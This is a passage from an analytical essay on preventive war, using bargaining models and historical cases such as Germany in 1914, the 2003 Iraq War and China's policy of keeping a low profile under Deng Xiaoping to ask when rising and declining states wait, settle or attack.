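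Edelstein's evidence is mainly useful as a reminder that preventive wars are rarer than a simple reading of the theory suggests. His explanation is harder to assess. Albert Wolf, who reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute, objected that Edelstein does not say how to measure a leader's time horizon. Without a separate measure, an analyst might infer a short horizon from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. Edelstein's remarks about Donald Trump illustrate the problem. In the Georgetown College interview, he described Trump's time horizon as very short. Later the same year, in Good Authority, he wrote that the Trump White House had time to focus on the longer-term threat from China. These could both be true if a president and his government have different horizons, but then it isn't clear whose horizon Edelstein's explanation depends on.

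### What waiting costs

So far, waiting has cost the rising state nothing except the concessions it chooses to make. Return to the original example, in which its price for a settlement was 0.77, and suppose that having no settlement costs it 0.1 this period in lost trade and extra arms. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the declining state attacks before the rise, leaving the rising state with only 0.3 in every later period. Waiting is then worth

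0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.67.

The least the rising state will accept in a settlement has dropped from 0.77 to 0.67. The risk of attack accounts for 0.09 of that 0.10 drop. The loss from having no deal accounts for only 0.01, because it lasts one period, while the damage from a war is permanent.

If the declining state also loses 0.1 this period by waiting, and a war would leave it with 0.5 in each later period, it would accept a permanent settlement that gives the rising state up to about 0.73. Both states then do better with any enforceable settlement between 0.67 and 0.73 than by waiting. When neither state lost anything by waiting, only a split at exactly 0.77 was acceptable to both.

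Whether the rising state should settle early depends on the offer and on how dangerous it is to wait. With the same cost of 0.1, it should accept the offer if the chance of attack is higher than in the table.

| Permanent share on offer | Chance of attack above which accepting is better |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 58% |
| 0.60 | 36% |
| 0.70 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 2% |

Even if the chance of an attack were 50%, the rising state should wait rather than accept half permanently, provided that the rise is only one period away. If the rise takes four periods, with the same loss from delay and the same risk of attack in each, waiting is worth only 0.46, and the rising state should accept half. A longer wait also makes it more likely that the rise won't happen. Wolf criticised Edelstein for assuming that China's rise would continue, when it could stall for many reasons. If the rise in the example has only an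 even chance of happening, the smallest share the rising state should accept now falls to about 0.64, even when delay itself loses it nothing.

An attack may do less damage than the example assumes. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, and 67 of them ended without a total military victory for either side. A rising state that survives a war may be able to resume its growth. If it can, waiting is worth more than 0.67.

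Waiting also carries risks that depend on third parties. Fearon notes that if a state holds out for better terms, the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the talks that led to the Single European Act. Allies can also start a crisis that neither large state wanted. In the Texas National Security Review, Edelstein argued that a war between the United States and China was more likely to begin with a clash between China and a US ally, such as Japan or the Philippines, than with a direct confrontation. He worried that smaller states might even provoke China to draw the United States in.

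Keeping quiet doesn't remove the risk of attack either. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that Iran insists its nuclear programme is peaceful, but would say the same if it were trying to shift the balance of power. It also discusses the 2003 Iraq War as a case in which the Bush administration attacked over a nuclear programme that did not exist.

Concessions may work better than silence. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of attack lowers the value of waiting by 0.0045. Conceding an extra 0.2 today lowers that value by 0.02, so the concession is worth making if it cuts the chance of attack by at least four and a half percentage points.

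## Why a declining state may attack first

A rising state that waits risks being attacked while its rival still has the advantage. Bargaining theory explains when such an attack would be rational. Scholars have argued for longer about whether declining states actually start most large wars. That dispute is mainly among realists, who explain international politics chiefly by the distribution of power.

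### Theories of who starts large wars

Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta, which began in 431 BC, to "the growth of Athenian power and the fear which this caused in Sparta". Chadefaux quotes this line as a standard example of the argument. Sparta, the state in relative decline, voted for war.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin described what a dominant state can do when the cost of keeping its position grows faster than its resources. It can raise more money, at home or from its allies. It can cut its commitments by withdrawing from some regions, sharing burdens or making concessions to the rising state. Or it can start a preventive war to weaken or destroy the rising state while the dominant state is still stronger. Gilpin thought that leaders who saw a choice between declining and fighting had usually fought.

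Levy was more cautious and treated the preventive motive as one of several contributing causes of war. In his 1987 article, he argued that the motive grows stronger when a state expects to decline quickly, to end up far weaker than its rival, and to face a war later anyway. A good chance of winning now with acceptable losses also strengthens it, but an enormous lead does not, because a rival that far behind is no immediate threat. The motive also depends on leaders' willingness to take risks, their security at home, and the army's political influence. In *Preventive War*, he later added that a permanent shift in power is more dangerous than a temporary one, and that a fast shift leaves less time to find allies or come to terms with the rival.

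Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) calls these situations windows. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack. Both give a state a reason to hurry, and both look larger to leaders who believe that attacking is easier than defending. Van Evera argued that European leaders mistakenly held this belief before 1914.

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the dominant military power once it expects to decline. The danger is greatest when the decline looks deep and inevitable. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival has the most to fear, because it cannot hope to reverse the trend by spending more on arms.

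Copeland's prediction depends on how many great powers there are. With several, a declining state may have to fight a coalition, and a costly victory over one rival could leave it too weak to resist the others. It will therefore attack only if it is much stronger than each of them. With only two, there is no third great power to exploit its losses or to protect it if it waits. Copeland thinks a declining state may then attack when it is merely equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. He notes that Sparta and Athens were roughly equal when they fought, as were Carthage and Rome.

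A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler took the opposite view in *The War Ledger* (1980). On their account, the dominant state shapes the international order to suit itself and its friends. A fast-growing state left out of that arrangement becomes dissatisfied and may fight for a better place once its power approaches the leader's. In their data on the strongest contenders since 1870, wars occurred only when one contender was overtaking another, and in only about half of those cases.

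Copeland objects that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, since it could win more easily later. He also argues that, by his opponents' own figures, Germany looked more like a dominant state than a challenger reaching parity. Organski and Kugler found that Germany had clearly overtaken Britain by 1913, and a later study by Kugler and William Domke found it almost as strong in 1914 as Britain, Russia and France combined. Organski and Kugler addressed this by comparing alliances instead of single states, because the German-led coalition had not yet overtaken its opponents.

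Which state fired first doesn't show which one wanted the war. A declining state that wants war may provoke its rival into starting it, so that allies and voters blame the other side. Levy points out that the rival's attack would then look the same as one it had wanted all along, and only the leaders' motives can distinguish the two cases. Copeland's theory predicts that the state pushing for war will be past its relative peak, and that its leaders will talk privately about how much worse a later war would be. Organski and Kugler's theory predicts an attacker that expects to keep growing and complains about its place in the existing order. Germany in 1914 was rising relative to Britain and declining relative to Russia, so its case fits both theories, and what its leaders said about each rival matters a great deal in deciding between them.

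### Germany in 1914

Russia was reforming its army and extending its railways towards the German border, and was due to finish around 1917. German military leaders thought they would be able to beat Russia on its own for years to come, but they were much less sure they could still beat Russia and its ally France together after 1917.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". In 1914 he told the foreign secretary that Germany could barely face a war with confidence and that its prospects would get worse. On 6 July, the day after Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support against Serbia, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg's secretary, Kurt Riezler, recorded him as saying that "the future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows". None of these remarks is about Germany's status or Britain, which favours Copeland's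 account over Organski and Kugler's.

Scholars still dispute how much this fear influenced German leaders. Copeland debated the question with the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Stephen Schuker in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). They disagree fundamentally about how German leaders ranked five possible outcomes of the crisis.

| Rank | Germany's preferences according to Copeland | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland describes it |
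|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with Austria's support | War confined to the Balkans |
| 2 | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | No change |
| 4 | No change | Continental war with Austria's support |
| 5 | Continental war without Austria's support | Continental war without Austria's support |

If the right-hand column is correct, Germany gambled on a local victory and lost. If Copeland is correct, no Russian concession during the crisis would have satisfied Germany.

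Copeland's case begins with the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, when Russian and Austrian forces stood ready to fight each other, as they would in 1914, but Germany held Austria back. Moltke wrote to his Austrian counterpart that a European war had to come sooner or later, but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs". Copeland infers that Germany was waiting to finish its military build-up and the Kiel Canal, and that it encouraged Austria in July 1914 because it was by then ready.

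Copeland's best evidence comes from the last days of peace. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, while a negotiated solution was still possible and weeks before the German army planned to attack in the east. Copeland sees no military reason for the declaration and concludes that Germany made it to stop Russia and Austria from reaching a deal. The same day, the Kaiser tried to halt the attack in the west after hearing that France might stay neutral. Moltke protested, according to an admiral's diary, that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

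Trachtenberg agrees that German leaders thought in preventive terms, but finds similar thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. He also argues that Germany's refusal to compromise until very late does not prove it wanted war. In a crisis the danger of war makes the other side give way, so a government that wants a good deal also has a reason to hold out. Copeland replies that France and Russia prepared to fight because they believed a German attack was days away, a motive this report calls pre-emptive, as distinct from Germany's preventive one.

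Schuker, too, places most of the blame on Germany, but he denies that the war was preventive. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, so in his view they were acting on a hypothetical threat. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thought their fears were fairly reasonable. Who is right about Russia matters less for the theory, because a state acts on what it expects. But if Schuker is right, a declining state may attack a rival that would never have threatened it.

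Copeland's view is not the consensus among historians. Annika Mombauer's review of the debate, *Guilt or Responsibility* (2015), reports that explanations centred on a single government have fallen out of favour. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is the best-known example of the newer approach. According to The New Criterion's *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2015), Clark argues that Moltke and the war minister urged preventive war, but that the Kaiser opposed it and civilians remained in control.

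Fear of Russian growth very probably made German leaders willing to risk a general war. The evidence that they preferred such a war to every peaceful outcome is weaker. Copeland relies partly on a remark of 8 July, in which Chancellor Bethmann said that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that a war confined to the Balkans was only second best, but Bethmann could have said the same if he was simply weighing two acceptable outcomes. Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August is stronger evidence that its leaders preferred a general war.

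The generals' pessimism is also evidence against the popular explanation that Germany went to war because its leaders expected an easy victory. Moltke had warned in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and later general staff studies cast doubt on the plan to surround the French army. If German leaders did not expect an easy victory, they must have expected waiting to be even worse.

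### When a state cannot see whether its rival is arming

Russia's army reforms were public knowledge, but states can sometimes arm in secret. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied what happens then in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observe that economic growth rarely shifts power both far and fast. Most large, rapid shifts happen because a state decides to build something, such as a nuclear weapon, and a rival can try to deter that decision.

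Whether deterrence works depends first on the size of the shift compared with the losses from a preventive war. Suppose a state would gain 40 by finishing a weapons programme and its rival would lose 40, while the rival would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war. The rival will attack if it sees the programme. If it would lose 50 by fighting, it will tolerate the programme.

It also matters whether the rival can detect the programme. Suppose the programme costs 15 to build and being attacked costs 60. If the rival is sure to detect it, no state will start one, because it would be attacked before it had the weapon. Power then does not shift, and there is no war. In this example, even a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state from starting.

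If the chance of detection were only 10 per cent and the rival never attacked without evidence, arming would be worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 − 15, or 15, so the state would always arm. But if the state always armed, the rival would attack even without evidence. In equilibrium, the state arms about 27 per cent of the time, and a rival that finds no evidence attacks half the time.

Most of those attacks are against states that aren't arming. A rival that has found nothing is willing to attack if it sees at least a 25 per cent chance of a hidden programme, since a quarter of 40 is 10, the cost of war. At that level of suspicion, three out of four attacks are mistaken. If a preventive war cost only 5, the threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent, and seven out of eight attacks at that threshold would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro prove more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the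 more likely states are to use it against targets that aren't arming.

They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States expected to lose little in a war and believed that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do it great harm. Inspectors found no active nuclear programme but could not prove there was none, and the Bush administration would not accept the remaining risk. On this reading, given those beliefs, it could be rational for the United States to attack a state that had no nuclear programme.

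The argument explains a preventive war against a state that was not rising, which models with full information cannot do. But it assumes that the administration's stated fear was sincere. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main rationale for the war, but that may not have been their motive. The administration also badly underestimated the war's costs, whereas both sides in the model know them.

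### Declining states that did not attack

Britain let the United States overtake it without going to war. In 1895 Washington demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. By then the American economy was larger than Britain's, and Britain had little prospect of catching up.

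Several of Levy's conditions were missing. British leaders did not think a later war with the United States was likely, and Canada would have been very hard to defend if Britain had started one early. Copeland's theory also explains fairly well why Britain did not attack. Britain had to worry about France, Russia and Germany, so even a successful war in North America would have left it exposed elsewhere. It could find allies instead, and it signed an alliance with Japan in 1902 and reached an understanding with France in 1904.

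In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller argues instead that declining democracies do not start preventive wars, and that they accommodate a rising state if it is also a democracy. The Anglo-American case fits both his explanation and Copeland's, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

The United States after 1945 is a harder case for Copeland. His theory predicts that an attack is easier when there are only two great powers, as there were then. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of 1949, and it kept a large nuclear lead for more than a decade afterwards. Some American officers and officials argued for preventive war, but the Truman administration rejected the idea in 1950 and the Eisenhower administration rejected it in 1954.

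The United States did not launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union partly because it had few bombs in the late 1940s, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply. Levy also cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought the American public would support such an attack only in great anger or fright. In Copeland's terms, the American decline was also neither deep nor inevitable. John Foster Dulles believed in 1955 that time favoured the larger American economy, even as the nuclear lead was shrinking.

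This defence is reasonable, but it shows how much the theory leaves open to interpretation. Copeland says that each key crisis of the early Cold War was started by the state that foresaw its own decline. If the theory can fit a declining state's attack, its risky diplomacy and its restraint, it needs a measure of expected decline that does not depend on what the state later did.

Restraint can also turn out badly. Britain and France did not respond with force when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, and fought a much stronger Germany three years later. Norrin Ripsman and Levy think Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary and wanted to gain time. Scott Silverstone instead emphasises the fear that even a successful preventive war would not solve the German problem and would leave a settlement few people thought legitimate.

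### How common preventive war is

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Copeland reports that declining great powers brought on both World Wars and seven earlier major wars. Schweller found that power shifts only sometimes led to war, and that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy considers the claim about democracies too strong, though he finds it plausible that they are more reluctant to start such wars.

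These counts differ largely because their authors count different things.

| Author | What makes a war preventive |
|---|---|
| Fritz Fischer, historian of Germany's war aims | The target really intended to attack within a few years |
| Levy | The attacker's main motive was to stop an adverse shift in military power |
| Jonathan Renshon, political scientist | The attacker wanted to forestall a grave threat, which may include a loss of status |

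The First World War arguably counts as preventive under Levy's rule but not under Fischer's, and excluding it suited Fischer's argument that Germany was the aggressor. Many more wars would count under Renshon's rule. Levy says he can't think of any war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause. For example, Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after Egypt bought a large quantity of Czech arms, but he argues that other conditions were also necessary.

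A more serious problem is that Copeland counts only major wars. His list can show that declining states often start them, but not how often decline leads to war, because it leaves out states that declined peacefully. Organski and Kugler included peaceful cases, but had only a handful of overtakings to study. Larger statistical studies usually measure power by the size of armies, economies and populations. Levy points out that these measures miss the sudden jumps that have frightened governments most, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway or a neighbour's nuclear programme. So nobody has a reliable estimate of how often states attack when they expect to decline.

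### Sanctions, sabotage and limited strikes

A state that fears decline has many options short of war. Levy lists arms building, alliances, economic renewal, containment and covert action. Sabotage can slow a rival without an open attack, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Israel has gone further, bombing a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007.

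A limited strike makes sense if it does real damage, the target is unlikely to hit back hard, and rebuilding would take years. But it can persuade the target to hide its next attempt. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme, which made it harder for other states to tell later whether Iraq was arming.

Economic restrictions carry a different risk because they may give a rising state a reason to attack when it would otherwise wait. Monteiro and Debs, who asked why Germany and Japan went to war while they were weak and rising, suggest that a stronger state may limit a weaker one's growth because it fears what that growth will pay for. The weaker state then expects to keep only part of what it produces, so it invests too little. If the losses from this underinvestment in peacetime are greater than the losses from a war, war becomes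 rational for the weaker state.

Suppose an investment of I yields twice the square root of I. The best choice is to invest 1, which returns 2 and leaves a gain of 1. A state that expects to keep only 30 per cent of the return will invest just 0.09, and the total gain to both states falls to 0.51. With two periods and a discount factor of 0.9, this waste amounts to 0.44 in present value. If each state loses 0.1 per period by fighting, their combined loss from war is 0.38, which is less than the waste, so no deal can prevent war. In the model, the share the weaker state keeps equals its chance of winning a war. If that chance were 50 per cent, the waste would be only 0.23, and the states would stay at peace.

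Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It depended on imported oil and metals, and American restrictions convinced its leaders that Japan's position would only get worse. Levy suggests that both sides may have been acting preventively, the United States to protect its global position and Japan to protect its regional one. Monteiro and Debs think trade institutions reduce this danger when they ensure that a powerful state would lose a lot by singling out one country for restrictions.

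## Deng Xiaoping's policy of keeping a low profile

China after 1989 is the usual example of a rising state that waited, unlike Japan, which was growing in 1941 and attacked anyway. Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, advised his colleagues to stay calm, build up the economy and avoid a leading role abroad. This advice became known as *taoguang yanghui*. Some American analysts read it as a plan to stay quiet until China was strong enough to demand more, while Chinese state media present it as simple modesty.

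### How the phrase became policy

Deng advised China to keep a low profile when it was isolated, after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. That September he urged senior officials to observe calmly, hold their ground and respond calmly. In December 1990 he said that China should not try to lead the developing countries, but that it had to do something in world affairs. In 1992 he said that China would have more influence if it first worked for some years without drawing attention. Writers disagree about whether he himself used the four-character Chinese phrase for keeping a low profile.

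Later compilers joined these remarks into one formula, but their versions differ. CIIDS (2016), a Chinese policy institute, gives four parts, the last of which is *taoguang yanghui*, and quotes "We must do something" as a separate remark. Hsin Chih Chen, a political scientist in Taiwan, ends his version with "doing something worthwhile". He points out that the US Department of Defense's version ends with "never claim leadership" instead, which removes the only part that calls for action.

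The phrase may not have guided policy in Deng's last active years. Yamazaki (2022), in *The Rise of the Taoguang Yanghui in Chinese Diplomacy*, argues that it became prominent only in the mid-1990s, when the Foreign Ministry and the Party theorist Zheng Bijian used it to restrain hardliners, including some in the army. Yamazaki also doubts that it was ever an official policy, because Chinese leaders were wary that mentioning it might attract criticism.

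If Yamazaki is right, statements that China should wait are weaker evidence of a long-term plan than they seem. An official who wants to calm a general will tell him that China should wait, even if the official would prefer that it never act. But the argument for waiting works only while China is weak, so the general can reopen the question once China is stronger.

### Hiding strength or keeping quiet

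The Chinese phrase literally means something like "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". The common English translation, "hide your strength, bide your time", implies that China will revise its policy once it is strong enough, whereas "keep a low profile" does not.

Xinhua's *Tao guang yang hui deng xiaoping biography*, a commentary from China's state news agency, says foreigners have misunderstood the phrase. It recounts a senior American diplomat asking when China would display the sword it was hiding under the table, and says others link the phrase to a saying that ten years is not too long to wait for revenge. But the more threatening translation does not come only from foreigners, since CIIDS also translates the phrase as "hiding our capacities and biding our time".

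Neither translation tells us much about what Chinese leaders intended, because a government would prefer the modest version whether or not it planned to assert itself later. Deng's 1992 remark is better evidence because it gives a reason for waiting. He expected China to have more influence after some years of quiet work, which matches the bargaining model's assumption about a rising state, but he did not say what China would use that influence for.

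### Leaving the islands to a wiser generation

Deng had already put off one dispute in public. It concerned a group of small, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, and that China calls the Diaoyu Islands. In October 1978, Deng visited Tokyo for the exchange of documents that brought a peace treaty into force. The Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), a translation of the Japanese minutes, shows him raising the islands at the end of a long conversation, as though he had just remembered them. He said the two leaders didn't need to discuss such a matter there, because "our generation may not have enough wisdom to resolve it," but the next probably would.

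At a press conference afterwards, he added that the issue was not urgent and that both governments had agreed to leave it out of earlier negotiations. In *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China owns the territory and does not give up sovereignty by postponing the question. It expects that developing the area's resources together in the meantime will make ownership easier to resolve eventually. Deng proposed the same approach to the Philippines in 1986 and 1988 for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea.

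This is close to the interim deal that a patient rising state should prefer. China left Japan in control for the time being and kept its whole claim for later. China's economy was far smaller than Japan's in 1978 and overtook it in 2010. In 2012, when the Japanese government bought some of the islands from a private owner, protests broke out in dozens of Chinese cities. The Japan Times' *Give Deng's proposal to share Senkaku resources a chance* (2012) observed that the two countries were no closer to agreement after 34 years. The governments even disputed the postponement itself. China Daily (2012) accused Japan's foreign minister of quoting only part of an earlier conversation and insisted that both sides had known the issue was sovereignty.

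Nothing in the minutes shows that Deng was waiting for China to grow stronger. He told Fukuda that China would probably still be poor after it had modernised, and that Japan would have advanced further by then. He may have meant this or been hiding his real expectations. He also had good reasons to avoid a quarrel over the islands that year. The Wilson Center's *Deng Xiaoping Visits Tokyo, October 1978 and February 1979* describes the two countries' shared strategic interests and Japan's support for Chinese modernisation.

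Deng's remarks on Taiwan in the same meeting fit the theory better. He was content with a gradual solution "when the time is ripe", and would accept continued economic ties between Taiwan and other countries. But he refused to promise the United States that China would never use force. Such a promise would have fixed the terms permanently, and keeping it would have meant giving up more as China's army improved.

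Even the policy on the islands had limits. In 1992 China passed a law on its territorial waters that named the islands as Chinese. According to Nishikura, the Foreign Ministry's draft did not name them, but the military insisted on including them. So China continued to postpone a solution while strengthening its legal claim.

### Doshi's reading

Rush Doshi's *The long game* (2021) makes the most detailed case that China was waiting for the balance of power to change. Doshi collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Party officials, and he argues that China's strategy has changed with its leaders' view of how powerful and threatening the United States is.

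Doshi argues that the Soviet collapse, the Gulf War and the American response to Tiananmen convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was their main adversary. From 1989 to 2008 they quietly worked to weaken American influence over China. They built submarines, mines and anti-ship missiles to keep the US Navy at a distance, and joined regional organisations partly to stop Washington from using them against China. Doshi calls the low profile of those years "instrumental and tactical". The 2008 financial crisis persuaded Chinese leaders that American power was declining, and they began to build a regional order of their own, with aircraft carriers, overseas bases and new institutions. Doshi dates a third, global phase from around 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump.

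The strongest evidence in Brookings' *Hu's to blame for China's foreign assertiveness* is that Chinese leaders themselves linked the policy of keeping a low profile to relative power. The article cites speeches in which Deng and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao based the policy on the "international balance of power", and infers that they expected the policy to expire.

Others see China as mainly concerned with its economy and stability at home. Deng's published talks from his southern tour (1992) open with the growth of the special economic zones, not with the United States. Wang Jisi, a Peking University scholar who helped develop the low-profile policy, doubted that any single strategy could cover all of China's interests. Chen and Wang (2011) expected the policy to continue with some modifications.

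These readings are hard to tell apart, because economic growth also pays for military power. If the policy's purpose was purely economic, China should have kept it after the 2008 financial crisis, because the country still depended on foreign trade. Hu instead revised it in 2009, which favours Doshi's view that the policy was tied to the balance of power.

Doshi's account doesn't quite match the bargaining model. A weak state that feels threatened has reason to stay quiet even if it never expects to grow stronger. The timing of China's shift in 2009 also fits the model less well. China's economy was then about a third the size of the American one, and its leaders expected it to keep growing, so a very patient state would have waited longer before risking a reaction. Perhaps Beijing thought that a weakened United States was less likely to react, or that nobody could overlook China's growth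 any more.

Ethan Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepts most of Doshi's framework but finds the evidence for a plan to displace the United States globally much thinner than the evidence about Asia. He also argues that a growing China was almost bound to become more ambitious, which is a fair criticism because almost any growing country will ask for more over time, whether or not it planned to.

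### Hu's revision and Xi's replacement

Hu announced the change to a conference of Chinese ambassadors in 2009. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* quotes him as saying that there had been "a major change in the balance of international forces". He kept *taoguang yanghui* but added one word to the other half of the formula, so that China should now "actively" accomplish something. Doshi considers this a substantial revision, because Party texts treat the two halves as opposites, and stressing one means moving away from the other.

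Qin Yaqing, a Chinese scholar of international relations, is sceptical of such readings, arguing that most writing on the subject wrongly treats the two strategies as opposites. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy* found both continuity and change in Hu's speech. In E-International Relations' *Hu Jintao's Foreign Policy Legacy*, Suisheng Zhao notes that Hu's government never openly abandoned Deng's policy.

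It isn't clear that China's behaviour changed when the slogan did. Many American analysts thought China became more assertive in 2009 and 2010, citing its diplomacy at the Copenhagen climate conference among other things. Johnston (2013) questioned whether this assertiveness was new in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, and Jerdén rejected the claim in *The Assertive China Narrative*. If they are right, Hu changed the slogan some years before China's conduct changed much. The clearest examples of Doshi's building phase came later. China's first aircraft carrier entered service in 2012, and its new development bank opened in 2016.

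Xi Jinping went further than Hu. In 2013 he told officials that diplomacy towards China's neighbours should be "striving for achievement" (*fenfa youwei*). *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Stevens, 2025) treats this as a replacement for Deng's policy and says that Xi used the wealth his predecessors had built to expand Chinese influence in East Asia. Poh and Li more cautiously describe Xi's first-term policy as transitional, partly because of problems at home and China's inexperience with wider responsibilities.

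Yan Xuetong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, defended the change in a 2014 article. He argued that keeping a low profile had served economic gains, but that a great power also needs friends and a reputation for keeping its commitments. Zhao (2015), in *The "New Normal" for China's Economy and Great Power Diplomacy*, argues more simply that a low profile no longer suits a country with China's growing influence. Neither argument depends on Deng having planned the change.

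### What China did in its territorial disputes

Slogans are weak evidence of what a state will do, and China's territorial disputes offer a better test of whether rising states put off settlements. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel examined all 23 disputes China had been involved in since 1949 and found that it had offered to compromise in 17. If rising states generally delayed, China should have postponed settling most of them.

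| Type of dispute | Number | China offered compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland (Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 |

Many of the compromises came early. In 1960 China accepted 18 per cent of the land it disputed with Burma and 6 per cent of that disputed with Nepal, and offered India a deal that would have left China with 26 per cent. In 1963 it gave up its whole claim to Afghanistan's Wakhan corridor. Fravel counts eight more compromises in the 1990s, when China's power was growing rapidly. By then it should have been able to demand more, especially from small neighbours. It split the disputed land evenly with Laos and Vietnam, but took only about 22 per cent of the land it disputed with Kazakhstan and 4 per cent of the Pamir mountains it disputed with Tajikistan.

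Fravel attributes these compromises to unrest at home. Ethnic minorities live along much of China's land border, and during a revolt a neighbour can shelter rebels or cut off their supplies. China therefore gave up land in return for help controlling its frontiers. The compromises happened mostly around the time of the Tibetan revolt of 1959, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen crisis and separatist violence in Xinjiang.

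In terms of the bargaining model, unrest made waiting more harmful to Beijing, which valued a quiet border more than a strip of mountain pasture. The compromises therefore rule out the claim that rising states always delay settlement, but not a version that accounts for the harm waiting can do.

China never offered a compromise in the other six disputes, over Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao, the Senkakus, the Spratlys and the Paracel Islands. Waiting helped China most clearly in Hong Kong. Britain began talks in 1982 by asking to keep sovereignty after 1997, and within eighteen months it was negotiating the details of the handover. This was mainly because Britain's lease on most of the territory was due to expire in 1997, which would have weakened its position even if China hadn't grown.

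It is also hard to show that China waited over these places because it expected to be stronger later. Fravel thinks the three homeland disputes were basically non-negotiable, because unification is so closely tied to the Party's legitimacy. A state that would never accept less than everything looks the same as one waiting for better terms. The offshore islands are more informative, since China gave one of them, White Dragon Tail Island, to North Vietnam, then an ally, in 1957. Fravel notes that delay is especially useful to a state that already holds most of the disputed land. China held none of the Senkakus, so delay alone would not have strengthened its position there.

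Fravel's dispute data end in 2005. Andrew Taffer thinks China's later behaviour is a reason to re-examine how it handles territorial conflicts. The remaining disputes are not typical of the original 23, because China has settled nearly all those in which it was willing to compromise.

A rising state can also be losing ground in a particular dispute. Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, measured each side's bargaining power by how much of the disputed land it held and how much force it could use there. Declines in China's local position explained most of the cases in which it used force. The motive was again preventive, although China's overall power was growing for much of that time. A rival may therefore get better warning from whether China thinks it is losing ground on a specific issue than from how fast its economy is growing.

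### What hiding adds to the bargaining model

A declining state acts on the shift in power it expects, so a rising state that makes its future power look smaller is less likely to face an attack. It also has to concede less to keep the peace.

In the earlier two-period example, B attacked because it knew that A's chance of winning a war would rise from 0.2 today to 0.7 tomorrow. Now suppose A can hide the rise until tomorrow, but B still knows how strong A is today.

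| What B thinks A's chance will be tomorrow | What B needs today to stay at peace | A's total over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no rise) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (the truth) | More than the whole prize, so B attacks | 0.28 |

A hides its rise completely, so it avoids the war and doesn't have to compensate B in advance. B ends up with 0.97, although it would have got 1.42 by fighting.

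B may suspect that A is hiding something. If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A will rise to 0.7, and otherwise expects no change, it needs 0.88 today instead of 0.79. If B puts the chance above about 47 per cent, it attacks whatever A offers. Even a state that isn't rising has to concede more when it is suspected, because it cannot prove it has nothing to hide.

A, the rising state, should hide its future growth but not its present strength, so that it looks hard to attack now and unlikely to demand much later. If B thought A's chance of winning was only 0.1 in both periods, war would look better to B, and B would want 0.89 today instead of 0.79.

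China's military choices before 2008 fit this description fairly well. Mines and submarines made it more dangerous to attack China but did not allow China to dominate distant seas. Doshi reports that China postponed aircraft carriers partly because they would have unsettled its neighbours. But he also says they were expensive and the United States could have sunk them, which would have been reason enough to wait.

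China could hardly hide its economic growth, which foreign companies and governments followed closely. It could more easily hide what it would demand once it was richer. Joining regional organisations may have helped, since Doshi thinks China hoped to reassure neighbours who might otherwise have joined an American-led coalition. But a slogan about hiding makes foreigners more suspicious once they have heard it. If American officials believe that China is biding its time, they may see each quiet year as part of the plan. China then gives up what it could have gained by being more assertive, and still doesn't reassure them.

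## Bargaining over chips and computing power instead of outcomes

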